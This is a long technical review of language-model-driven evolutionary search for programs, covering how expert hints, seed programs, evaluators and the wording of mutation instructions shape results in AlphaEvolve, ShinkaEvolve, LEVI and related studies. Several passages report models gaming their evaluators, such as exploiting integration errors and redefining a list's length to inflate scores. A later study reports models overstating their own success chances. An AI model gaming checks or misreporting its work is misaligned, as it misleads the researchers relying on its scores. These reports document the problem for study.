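Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It beat the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. Most of the results they highlight, including the 4 × 4 one, came from a simple initial program. For some sizes, they got further improvements by putting their own ideas into the initial program, such as adding randomness to the evaluation function or using an evolutionary method. They present this as a sign that researchers and AlphaEvolve can collaborate. They don't identify these sizes or report scores with and without the added ideas, so it's unclear how many of the 14 records depended on those ideas.

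### Advice and formulation in 67 mathematical problems

The white paper also covers more than 50 problems in mathematics. Most of the discoveries were on problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to formulate them. Both later took part in the larger study by Georgiev and colleagues, which covers 67 problems and describes several cases in which the user changed something and a better result followed.

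| Problem | Before | What people changed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikodym sets (more points left out is better) | About q log q points left out | Told the model that leaving out about q^(3/2) is possible | About q^(3/2) points left out |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | No improvement on 2.6571 | Supplied code for a known construction | 2.6390 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5 | Gave hints, including some related to a published construction | About 1.533 |
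| An uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | Described the candidate functions differently, with more parameters | 0.3216 |

A Nikodym set is a subset of a finite grid of q × q points. Every point in the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. If q is 10,201, then q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, so the hint improved the result by roughly a factor of ten, ignoring constants. The hint gave only the size of a known solution, not a method. Georgiev and colleagues call the effect curious. The formula may have helped the model recall the published construction, in which case the hint worked by drawing on the model's prior.

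The researchers gave much more help with difference bases. A difference basis is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} covers 1 to 6 with four numbers, and its score is 4²/6, or about 2.67. Without advice, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record. It did so only after the researchers chose the mathematical idea behind the improvement, Singer difference sets (a known family of efficient sets), and gave it correct code for generating them.

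In the Hardy–Littlewood case, where mathematicians already know the best possible value is about 1.5675, the new solutions were essentially variations on the hints. This fits Georgiev and colleagues' general remark that AlphaEvolve gets as much as it can out of advice while keeping the gist of it. How insightful a hint is can therefore affect whether the search reaches a better region of the search space or stays in a mediocre one.

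Human choices hindered the search on the first problem the team attempted, a question about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. They asked the model for a function directly, then had the evaluator try thousands of simple transformations they had chosen in advance, which limited the search. They also allowed arbitrary functions, so the model proposed highly irregular ones that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the numerical integration. In hindsight, the researchers would allow only step functions and let the model write the search method.

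Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve "always" performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful expert advice almost always led to significantly better results. The individual cases support this, but they are uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons. The researchers don't give scores for experts and non-experts working on the same problem, and a second attempt may benefit from a better set-up or luck as well as the hint.

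### Problems that needed little preparation

Other problems needed very little human help. In one version of the Kakeya needle problem, the goal is to overlap n thin triangles that point in different directions so that together they cover as little area as possible. With no hints, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction for particular values of n within 5 to 10 evolution steps, or about one to two hours.

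Georgiev and colleagues advised the model several times when they set a more ambitious goal on the same problem, which was to find one readable rule that works for every n. The first programs did worse than the published construction for large n. The researchers told the model to avoid the approach it had been using, but the next programs also fell short. The researchers then suggested the published construction as a starting point. The resulting programs worked well, except that the area jumped when n was just above a power of two, so the researchers revised the prompt again to reduce the jumps. The amount of help therefore depended on the goal as well as the problem.

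AlphaEvolve improved the bounds on several problems about functions convolved with themselves, using a simple set-up. The researchers limited the candidates to step functions with equal steps, as earlier work had done. In a quick experiment on one of these problems, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other mathematicians then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. The team let the experiment run for longer, and within a few hours AlphaEvolve had also found that gradient-based methods work well. It eventually reached 0.961. Nearly the same set-up improved the bounds on two related problems.

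Quick success can also mean that the model had already learned the answer. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, where the best function is the bell curve, AlphaEvolve proposed that curve immediately or after one or two iterations. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the inequality from the formula in the scoring code. Because the solution was already in the model's prior, this problem needed little human preparation and almost no search.

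Most of the easy cases also relied on a format that people had developed through earlier failures. In "search mode", each candidate is a program that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. A single call to the model can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. The team had not yet thought of this format when they tried their first problem, but they could later reuse it on new problems with almost no extra effort.

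### What eleven mathematicians changed between runs

The study by Bäuerle and colleagues shows how this works for users outside the development team. The 11 mathematicians came from universities in the US and Europe, and some of them rarely wrote code. They ran 2,300 experiments, about 200 per person. They worked on many problems and often started an experiment just to try an idea, so this average is not the number of corrections a single problem needed. Still, they usually ran more than one experiment per problem. One typical participant did a series of short runs on a question about matrices, adjusting the set-up each time, before the runs that lasted several days.

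The mathematicians revised the scoring in particular, often because it gave the search too little guidance. One participant wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in many dimensions) as possible. The evaluator gave no credit for coming close, so the search found an easy solution and then tried new ideas with no sign of which were promising. The remedy proposed after a discussion with the AlphaEvolve team was to accept incomplete solutions but subtract a large penalty for each missed edge. This would let the search move through incomplete solutions towards a complete one, as in the two-step example in the first section.

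Other revisions closed loopholes. In one run, the model created a new type of list and redefined its length, which raised the score without solving the problem. Participants responded to loopholes by adding secondary measures, such as a count of violated conditions, or by restarting with a stricter evaluator. An automated critic checked each new set-up for known loopholes, but new loopholes still appeared often during the search.

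Participants also filled gaps in their problem statements after looking at early results, and some deliberately wrote short descriptions, expecting to correct whatever the set-up assistant produced. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking". A mathematician who adds a penalty after seeing a useless solution is putting new knowledge into the search, though a reader can't tell from the final program that this happened partway through.

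### Hours of set-up and months of practice

The estimate by Georgiev and colleagues of a few hours' preparation per problem is for a team that already has experience with AlphaEvolve. Bäuerle and colleagues report that experts inside Google spent "many months" getting that experience, learning which problem statements and scores lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that they became better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice. Their estimate therefore leaves out much of what made the later problems quick, such as the invention of search mode. It also seems to cover only the initial preparation, not the attention people later gave to results and revised prompts, as in the Kakeya case.

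The outside mathematicians didn't have to repeat those months of learning, because the set-up assistant gave them some of the lessons. For example, the experts had found that on the kissing number problem, AlphaEvolve does better with a time-limited search that improves the points and the search method together than with a direct request for points. The assistant steers users towards that kind of search. The participants also had a 45-minute introduction, which included help with their first research question, and a shared channel for asking the developers questions. They had no strict limits on computing, so a failed experiment was only a small setback.

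So a few hours is a credible estimate of the extra work per problem, but a user can now draw on months of other people's experience in that time by using a prompt someone else wrote. Neither study reports how long a newcomer without this help would take to get from a first idea to a working set-up.

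## What happens when expert hints are removed from the prompt

Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse without its written context, but they didn't publish the context they removed. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did a similar experiment with a public prompt. They ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Sakana AI released in 2025, three times with the expert advice in its default prompt and three times without it.

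ShinkaEvolve searches over programs much as AlphaEvolve does. It draws parents from an archive of scored programs, with a bonus for unusual ones, and asks language models to edit them. It rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones. Every ten rounds or so, a model reviews the programs and adds recommendations to the prompt.

### ShinkaEvolve's advice on packing circles

The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt gives several kinds of help:

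- **Target:** the best known sum is 2.635, and the model should try to beat it.
- **Sizes:** the best arrangement probably has circles of different sizes, and a purely hexagonal pattern may fail near the edges.
- **Positions:** some circles could go in the corners and along the edges, with larger ones in the middle.
- **Method:** the model could use simple physics-based simulations, or two optimisers from Python's SciPy library (linear programming and SLSQP) to choose the radii once the centres are fixed.

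The advice about SciPy is probably the most valuable. With the centres fixed, two circles don't overlap as long as their radii add up to no more than the distance between their centres, and each radius can be at most the distance to the nearest wall. Linear programming can find the best radii under these constraints. A program that follows the advice only has to search for the 52 coordinates of the centres, instead of all 78 coordinates and radii.

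The minimal prompt states the task, specifies the function to write, gives the program's time limit, and includes code that checks a packing. It still contains some advice, because it addresses the model as an expert in numerical optimisation. The default prompt addresses the model as a mathematician who specialises in circle packing. Both sets of runs also began from ShinkaEvolve's default initial program, which contains an approximate method for calculating radii.

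With the default prompt, all three runs found the sum reported in the ShinkaEvolve paper. With the minimal prompt, one run out of three did. Gideoni and colleagues call this a drastic difference, but six runs are too few to establish one. If the prompt made no difference, dividing four successes and two failures at random into two groups of three would give a split this uneven 40% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.4). The same success rates over nine runs per prompt would give a p-value of about 0.01.

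The researchers also report only whether each run succeeded, so the two unsuccessful runs could have missed by a tiny margin. The one success with the minimal prompt shows that ShinkaEvolve can find the packing without the hints. If the hints help, they do so by making success more frequent.

### Two searches without selection

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods.

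**Independent sampling** sends the same prompt to the model 2,000 times and keeps the best program. No candidate influences any other, so nothing evolves.

**Sequential conditioned sampling** generates 20 programs, picks three at random, regardless of score, from those that ran successfully, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten generations it starts again from scratch. Six of these cycles produce 1,200 programs.

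When the researchers gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to these methods, both did worse on circle packing than they had with the minimal prompt.

| Method | Minimal prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2.632 | 2.626 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 2.63590 | 2.621 |

The losses of 0.006 and 0.015 are large for this problem, where AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record by about 0.002. But each loss is a single result, with no measure of how much it would vary across repeated experiments.

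Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's designers wrote the hints after watching their own system fail. A warning about a mistake helps a system that often makes it, but may only distract a system that usually makes a different one. Another possible explanation is that the expert prompt gives so much detail about where circles should go that the model lays them out by hand, while the minimal prompt mentions numerical optimisation in its first line. Nobody has tested either explanation.

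Independent sampling did succeed with a different kind of help. In an earlier version of the study, the prompt included a function that calculates the best radii exactly for any given centres. With this function and 1,000 samples, independent sampling found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve. Like FunSearch's skeleton, the function provides human knowledge as working code.

The same hints can help one system and harm another, so comparing two systems with different prompts is a poor test of which one searches better. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave all three methods the same minimal prompts on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, although it probably had a much larger budget and more expert help.

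| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
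| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both counts include two ties. Without the ties, sequential sampling won four times and lost three times, which is about what two equally good methods would produce. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem, because the experiments were expensive, and the circle-packing test had shown that its runs can give different results even with the same prompt. So the simple methods are competitive, as the title claims, but the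 table doesn't show that they are better.

The researchers don't seem to have handicapped ShinkaEvolve. Two of the three have worked at Sakana AI, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs. The researchers also adjusted several settings in ShinkaEvolve's favour because, with its default settings, it was not competitive.

These results are surprising given the ablations of OPRO, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which removing feedback or evolution clearly hurt performance. One likely reason is that each candidate here is a program that can run its own numerical search for five minutes. A strong model can write a good optimiser in one attempt, which leaves less for the outer search to improve. This doesn't explain every row, though. On the kissing number and on sums and differences of sets, all three methods ended far below AlphaEvolve, and the table doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve's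 advantage came from its search, its budget or the knowledge people gave it.

### A better formula for the uncertainty inequality

All the methods in the table stopped at the same value on the uncertainty inequality. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation to see whether it was limiting the methods.

The inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest radius beyond which f is never negative. If f is symmetric about zero, and neither f(0) nor f̂(0) is positive, then

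A(f) · A(f̂) ≥ C

for some constant C. Nobody knows the largest C for which this always holds. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on it, so the aim is to find a function for which the product is as small as possible.

Earlier mathematicians had looked at functions of the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) e^(−πx²)

where the H's are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, evaluated at √(2π)x. Each of these functions is its own Fourier transform, so the product is simply A(f)². The mathematicians chose the coefficients numerically and got 0.3523. AlphaEvolve used the same formula and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods.

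Gideoni and colleagues then added four more terms, up to α₇H₂₈. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the original versions cause numerical errors at high degrees. With the new formula and the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. By these rounded figures, changing the formula improved the bound by about 0.0039, roughly twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching within the old formula.

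The new formula includes all the old functions, since the extra coefficients can be zero. The best possible bound could therefore only stay the same or improve. The researchers didn't know which coefficients would improve it, but the automated methods found some that did. Only people could have enlarged the search space, because the formula was part of the evaluator, which none of the three methods can edit. Bounds below 0.3482 are possible, since the reformulation by Georgiev and colleagues had already led to 0.3216.

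The researchers also made three search spaces smaller. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, the radii summed to 2.514 for all three methods, compared with about 2.64 without the limit. When candidates for the second autocorrelation inequality could have only ten steps, the bound fell from about 0.896 to 0.868 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.867 for the simple methods. The same limit worsened the minimum-overlap bound from 0.3809 to 0.3824 for all three. The methods scored almost the same in each smaller space, which suggests that on these problems $20 is enough for any of them to get close to the best result the formulation allows.

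### Hints that mislead and hints that unblock

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report examples of hints with opposite effects. They applied three open-source systems (ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and GEPA) to ten problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling jobs and balancing loads.

One problem was to order database transactions so that they conflict as little as possible. Hints about grouping transactions into batches steered the search towards poor designs. Without the hints, OpenEvolve found a greedy rule that was 30% faster. In their case study of this task, Cheng and colleagues report that OpenEvolve's best policy matched a published greedy algorithm, probably because the algorithm was in the model's training data. If the rule found without hints also came from training data, removing the hints gave the model's prior more influence, and on this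 task that prior was a better guide than the hints.

Hints helped on two other problems after the search had stalled. In the first, the program must spread the parts of a large model over many processors so that none is overloaded. The search stopped improving after 12 rounds when the prompt gave only generic advice to use optimisation techniques. The researchers then added a hint about proportional allocation, and the score rose by 28%. In the second, called Cloudcast, the program must send data cheaply from one cloud region to several others. The search stalled after eight rounds, and the researchers then suggested a shared tree of routes instead of a separate path to each destination. This hint raised the score by 48%, while a search that continued with the generic prompt made no further progress.

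The hint about proportional allocation led the model to Hamilton's method, an eighteenth-century procedure for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng and colleagues write that GEPA "rediscovered" Hamilton's method on the same problem, and they list it among the techniques that models brought in from distant fields. They don't make clear whether the run in that example had received the hint. If it had, the model supplied a specific version of a general idea that came from a person.

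Cheng and colleagues recommend starting without hints and adding them only when progress stops. This gives the model a chance to find something the researchers hadn't thought of. It also means people write the hints in response to a particular failure, and such hints may not transfer to another system if Gideoni and colleagues are right about ShinkaEvolve's prompt.

### Weak, strong and varied starting programs

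Seed programs can also mislead a search. In the Can't Be Late problem, a program must finish a computing job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. It can rent discounted cloud machines, which the provider may take back at any time, or pay full price for reliable ones. Cheng and colleagues started one search from a simple greedy rule and another from Uniform Progress, the best published algorithm. The search from the greedy rule gave the better result. The researchers think the stronger seed restricted exploration, so the model made small adjustments to Uniform Progress instead of looking for a different approach.

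In another problem, LLM-SQL, the program reorders a table so that a language model reading it row by row can reuse more of its earlier computation. The search stagnated when it started from a weak seed that never reordered the columns. Starting from the best published algorithm, OpenEvolve found a version that was about three times as fast.

Every run that scored above 0.74 on LLM-SQL began with a mixture of starting programs, or seeds. OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations, and none passed that score when all of them began with the published algorithm. When they began with programs of different designs, some of them simple, one population reached 0.7755. This fits EvoPrompt's results, where picking the best seeds was no better than picking at random.

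In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) studied the start of a search more systematically. They combined four ways of requesting a new candidate with three ways of choosing parents, all based on earlier systems such as OPRO and EvoPrompt. They tested the resulting 12 search methods on five tasks, including circle packing and Can't Be Late. The median score of the first 15 candidates helped predict the best score at the end.

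That correlation alone doesn't prove that early candidates matter, because a better search method could improve both the early scores and the final one. To test whether they do, the researchers used part of the budget to generate independent variations of the original seed. They stopped when the best score levelled off, then started the ordinary search from the best candidates. For ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and a third system, optimize_anything, they used only the single best candidate. With the same total number of tokens, final scores rose by 2% to 21%.

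The stopping rule needs more testing, since Sakarvadia and colleagues chose its thresholds by looking at score curves from the same tasks. They present the rule as a proof of concept.

A model wrote the improved seeds, so the search can get some of the advantage of a good starting program without an expert writing it. People still supplied the original seed, the task instructions and the evaluator that identified the best variation.

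These gains seem to conflict with the failure of the stronger seed in Can't Be Late, a task that both studies used. The explanation may be that the high-scoring seeds were different kinds of program. Uniform Progress is a short, finished algorithm built around one formula, and it may be hard to improve without replacing that formula. A seed chosen as the best of many model-written variations may have more parts that another edit can improve. If so, a seed's score only partly predicts how well a search starting from it will do.

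### LEVI and its hand-written templates

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) argues that a well-designed search can make up for a smaller language model. The system first has a model write several starting programs that differ as much as possible. It then sorts programs into cells by features such as the number of loops, and keeps only the best program in each cell so that one successful design can't take over. A small model makes about 90% of the changes. A larger one occasionally receives the best programs from several groups and has to propose an approach that none of them uses.

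LEVI got the best score on six of seven systems problems from the suite that Cheng and colleagues used. It cost $4.50 on most of them, while the published runs of competing systems had budgets of $15 to $30. But those runs used their own prompts, so the human-written text differed along with the search method and the models.

Tanveer also ran a more controlled comparison. LEVI, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA all used the same small model, with 750 evaluations per run and three runs each. On transaction scheduling, LEVI averaged 67.6, OpenEvolve 59.9 and GEPA 54.4. Tanveer doesn't list prompts among the shared conditions, so the systems may have kept their own instructions here too.

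Much of LEVI's search design is text that Tanveer wrote. The template for starting programs instructs the model to write a "FUNDAMENTALLY DIFFERENT ALGORITHM", not to make minor changes to existing programs, and to look for information in the problem that earlier programs ignore. The template for the larger model lists greedy methods, dynamic programming and several other families of algorithm, and instructs the model to identify which ones are missing. These instructions apply to many problems and don't reveal the answer to any of them, but they reflect a human's prior beliefs about how to search.

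The part of LEVI that mattered most in its ablations, the set of specially written starting programs, relies on one of these templates. Without those programs, the average score fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on transaction scheduling and from 50.2 to 42.3 on a version of Can't Be Late. This ablation also placed the archive's cells on a uniform grid instead of fitting them to the starting programs, so the missing programs may account for only some of the loss.

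Another ablation comes closer to testing the title's claim. Tanveer kept the step that asks for a new approach but gave it to the small model. The table shows each version's average score across three runs, after $0.50 of model calls.

| Problem | Full LEVI | Small model only | Both models, no request for a new approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 64.7 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| Can't Be Late | 51.6 | 50.2 | 51.2 |
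| Balancing load across processors | 63.9 | 57.2 | 60.5 |

The larger model made little or no difference on the first two problems, which supports the claim. On load balancing, however, search design did not substitute for the larger model. The small model's three runs all stopped at about 57.2, and neither the archive nor the instructions improved on that.

The last column shows results for a version that removes the request for a new approach and mixes calls to the two models at random. On load balancing, this version averaged 3.4 points lower than the full system, but individual runs varied so much (60.0 to 66.1 for the full system, 57.1 to 63.9 without the request) that the difference could be due to chance. This version also changes which model does which job, so it doesn't test the wording alone.

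None of LEVI's ablations changes only the instructions while keeping the search and models fixed. A fairer test of the search design would give OpenEvolve LEVI's instruction to write fundamentally different starting programs, or run LEVI with a plain request for new ones. Gideoni and colleagues recommend matching the models, search space and domain knowledge in any comparison between search methods.

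## How the wording of a mutation instruction narrows the variation

Unlike LEVI's ablations, the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by changing only the line that requests a mutated program. With most of their 50 wordings, the model kept returning to the same few programs. A handful produced more new designs, and one matched the variety of random editing.

### A chain of mutations with no scoring

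The programs in this experiment steer an agent around a grid. Their language has only three control-flow commands (IF, WHILE, and PROGN, which runs two statements in order), three logical operators (AND, OR and NOT), four sensor checks, three directions and four actions. One example program in the paper first turns the agent left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves it forward, then keeps turning it right until there is a resource ahead.

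To get a program's skeleton, the researchers keep the control flow and replace every action, direction, sensor check and logical operator with a label for its type. FunSearch uses "skeleton" in a different sense. The example's skeleton is an IF with a sensor check and two unspecified actions, followed by a WHILE with a logical operator, a sensor check and one unspecified action. Changing the left turn to a right turn gives a new program with the same skeleton, while adding a second IF changes the skeleton. About 9,000 valid programs share the example's skeleton.

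Each chain starts from one program. The model receives the rules of the language, the current program and the instruction line, and returns a changed program. Invalid programs go back to the model for repair, and the first valid one becomes the next parent, however good or bad it is. After 300 steps, the researchers count the distinct programs and skeletons the chain visited.

In an ordinary search, variety can shrink because the evaluator favours one design or because the model keeps writing the same thing, and it's hard to tell which. These chains have no evaluator, so any narrowing has to come from the operator, meaning the model, its prompt and the validity check. The researchers also ran chains with a classical operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code. Those chains kept finding new programs, so the language allows enough different programs for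 300 steps of exploration.

The set-up makes repetition easy because the prompt contains only the current program and no record of what the model wrote two steps earlier. OPRO's prompt, by contrast, lists past attempts and includes an instruction to write something different from them.

### Fifty wordings of one line

The researchers ran one chain for each wording from each of three starting programs, using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Of the 150 chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. They then ran four wordings 30 times each from the medium-sized starting program. The table shows the averages, with the classical operator's results from all three starting programs for comparison.

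| Instruction line | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (random subtree mutation) | about 270 | about 143 |

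With the wording "a small mutation applied", most chains spent all 300 steps in one or two skeletons. The model may have just been following the instruction, since swapping one direction for another is a small change and even 300 such swaps never alter the structure. This doesn't explain why the chains visited only 52 programs, because the starting program's skeleton allows far more than the 9,000 combinations of the shorter example. Many steps must have led back to earlier programs. In one chain with the "minor but meaningful" wording, the model spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

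Wordings that didn't specify a small change also produced little structural variety. Nine of the 50 wordings don't indicate the size of the mutation, as in "Produce a program variant obtained via mutation." Their chains visited between 3 and 20 skeletons.

Gurkan and colleagues find the effect of wording difficult to predict. In one of their examples, five requests for slight, small or minor changes each led to only 4 programs from the smallest starting program, while "minor but meaningful" led to 41. The contrast reverses with the largest starting program, from which the same five wordings led to between 155 and 241 programs and "minor but meaningful" led to 119. Each of these figures also comes from a single chain, which can be far from typical. For example, the first chain using the "exploratory modifications" wording from the medium-sized program visited 162 programs, well below that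 wording's later average of 269.

In the full results, only five wordings visited more than 20 skeletons from all three starting programs. Two of them contain "exploratory", two contain "creative" or "creatively", and one contains "structural changes". None of the other 45 wordings uses any of these terms. The terms are a reasonable first guess for a designer who wants variety, although close paraphrases can fail. The wording with the phrase "introduces a change to the existing structure" visited no more than 7 skeletons.

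The starting program's size had a modest effect on the number of skeletons, with medians of 7 for the small program, 5 for the medium one and 9 for the large one. It had a large effect on the number of distinct programs, where the medians were 37, 40 and 150, because a longer program has more places where the model can swap one direction or action for another. The paper describes the effect of size as modest, which fits the skeleton counts but not the counts of distinct programs.

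The 87% figure also depends on which wordings were in the sample. Of the 50 lines ChatGPT wrote, 19 specify small, slight, subtle, minor or incremental changes, and only four contain "creative", "creatively" or "exploratory". More lines of the second kind would probably have lowered the percentage. The experiment shows that wording can greatly change variety under one model, but it doesn't measure how often the instructions in working systems cause this much repetition.

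### The same wordings on seven models

The researchers also gave the four selected wordings to seven models, counting versions with and without reasoning (extra text generated before the answer) as separate models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the least variation, with as few as 6 programs and a single skeleton in 300 steps. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced the most, with up to 301 programs, including the starting one, and 225 skeletons, which is more skeletons than random mutation found.

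The ranking of the models by variety stayed largely the same across the four wordings. A model that repeated itself under "minor but meaningful" also tended to do so under "exploratory modifications". So the model's prior has a large effect of its own, and a designer who finds a good wording for one model can't expect the same amount of variety from another. The researchers tested two models with and without reasoning, and both produced more variety with it.

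This comparison is less reliable than the 30-run one because each model had only one chain per wording, and every chain began from the same program. GPT-5 Mini without reasoning also needed up to 15 repair attempts per step, while the other models had five, and its backup model did use reasoning. The paper concludes that convergence is worse in smaller models, but Claude Sonnet 4 isn't the smallest of the seven. Results could also differ in a language such as Python, which models have seen far more often in training than this miniature one.

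The experiment doesn't measure behaviour either. In the example program, swapping the left turn and the forward move would make the agent walk into walls, yet the skeleton would be unchanged. Adding a double NOT would change the skeleton but not what the agent does. A count of 1.7 skeletons may therefore understate the useful variety in a chain.

### Asking for a change of a given size

If the word "small" can keep a chain in one skeleton, a designer might try specifying the size of the change more exactly. Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, tested this with LLaMEA, a system that evolves optimisation algorithms. LLaMEA's original mutation instruction let the model choose between refining a program and redesigning it. The researchers replaced it with a request to change 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the code, then measured how much had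 actually changed.

GPT-3.5-turbo changed a large share of the code whatever percentage the prompt specified, and more detailed wording didn't help. GPT-4o came closer to the target, and longer instructions brought it closer still, especially for targets of 2%, 5% and 10%. The most effective human-written instruction converted the percentage into a number of lines for the given program and required all other lines to stay the same. So the same instruction can limit the variation with one model and have almost no effect with another.

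Yin and colleagues next had the search program draw a new size for every mutation. For a program of n lines, it picks a number of lines α between 1 and n/2 with probability

P(α) ∝ α^(−1.5)

A one-line change is then about 32 times as likely as a ten-line change, but large changes still occur occasionally. The researchers report that this can speed up the search with GPT-4o, based on five runs of each version. People express their preferred size of change as a probability distribution, so the model no longer has to interpret a word such as "small". The model still has to follow the number it receives. The right amount of change also doesn't guarantee variety, because a chain could alternate between two programs and change exactly 5% of the code at every step.

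Another test, in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, used four mutation instructions that call for progressively larger changes of meaning. The task is Contexto, a word game in which the player looks for a hidden word and learns how each guess ranks by similarity to it. Each candidate is a category with three words to try. The "small" instruction is to refine the category, and the "large" one is to take a broad new direction. But the paper doesn't report how much the categories changed under each instruction, so it's unclear whether the model made larger changes when asked to.

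With each proposal, the study had the model estimate the chance that its best word would rank among the 100 closest to the target. All three models gave estimates that were far too high.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

The models also gave a reason for each proposal, which the program added to the prompt for the next mutation. To test whether the reasons mattered, the researchers repeated 754 mutations in four versions: with the real reason, an unrelated reason, filler text of the same length, or no reason. The real reason had no detectable benefit. The data rule out an improvement of more than about 250 places, in a game where ranks went up to almost 80,000.

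A model-written explanation in the prompt can have no measurable effect on the next proposal, while a few words in the instruction line can determine whether a chain visits 2 skeletons or 140. Reading a prompt is therefore not enough to identify which parts matter. Models' descriptions of their own changes were also unreliable, so they can't replace measuring the changes.

### Variation without a mutation instruction

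Some operators need no mutation instruction. In language model crossover, Meyerson and colleagues put several parents in a prompt, one per line, and take the model's continuation as new candidates. This works because language models learn to continue patterns during training. FunSearch uses a similar prompt, with numbered functions and almost no English.

One test of the method used strings of six binary digits, such as 011000, and a small Pythia model. With as few as three parents in the prompt, the model reliably produced valid new strings. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, and with five the model copied a parent more often. In another test, the parents were either all close to a string of ones or all close to a string of zeros, and the offspring resembled their parents.

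Without an instruction, most of the narrowing comes from the parents. The model in effect estimates what the parents have in common and samples from that, so a population of similar candidates tends to produce more of the same. Removing the mutation instruction therefore removes one human prior but doesn't make the operator neutral. The operator was also less efficient than classical crossover and mutation on a simple task, producing a string of ten ones in 16 of 20 runs, while the classical operators succeeded in all 20. Meyerson and colleagues didn't run long chains without selection, so their results can't show whether omitting the instruction gives more variety than including one.

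Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, also generated candidates without a language model. Their system, PromptQuine, mutates a prompt by deleting random tokens. The language model only answers the test questions, so its tendencies when generating text don't affect which candidates appear.

The resulting prompts often read as gibberish. In a pilot study with a simpler search, the researchers started from a published prompt that asks the model to work out a problem step by step to be sure of the right answer. That prompt scored 81.5% on the arithmetic set MultiArith with InstructGPT. Deleting five words left "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which scored 86.7%. Wang and colleagues mostly prune worked examples rather than instructions. They claim in their abstract that the pruned prompts "always" match or beat the best automatic prompt optimisers, but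 their introduction limits this to several tasks.

A model asked to improve a prompt would be very unlikely to write that sentence. Each grammatical gap requires an unlikely token, and the probabilities multiply. If three gaps each had a probability of one in a thousand, the whole sentence would have a probability of at most one in a billion. Truncated sampling might exclude it altogether. Random deletion can reach the sentence in five single-word steps, and a 15-word prompt allows only about 33,000 combinations of deletions. Models write fluent text by default, so searches based on instructed rewriting probably miss many prompts like this one. This is an inference from how sampling works, as the researchers didn't count how often a rewriting model produces such prompts.

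Selection is still important when the operator makes blind edits, because random deletion alone is an inefficient way to find good prompts. The researchers compared random search with evolutionary search on two language tasks, using 1,000 distinct pruned prompts for each method, and counted how many beat the average result of their simpler search. As the starting prompts became longer and good deletions rarer, random search's success rate fell towards zero relative to evolutionary search's.

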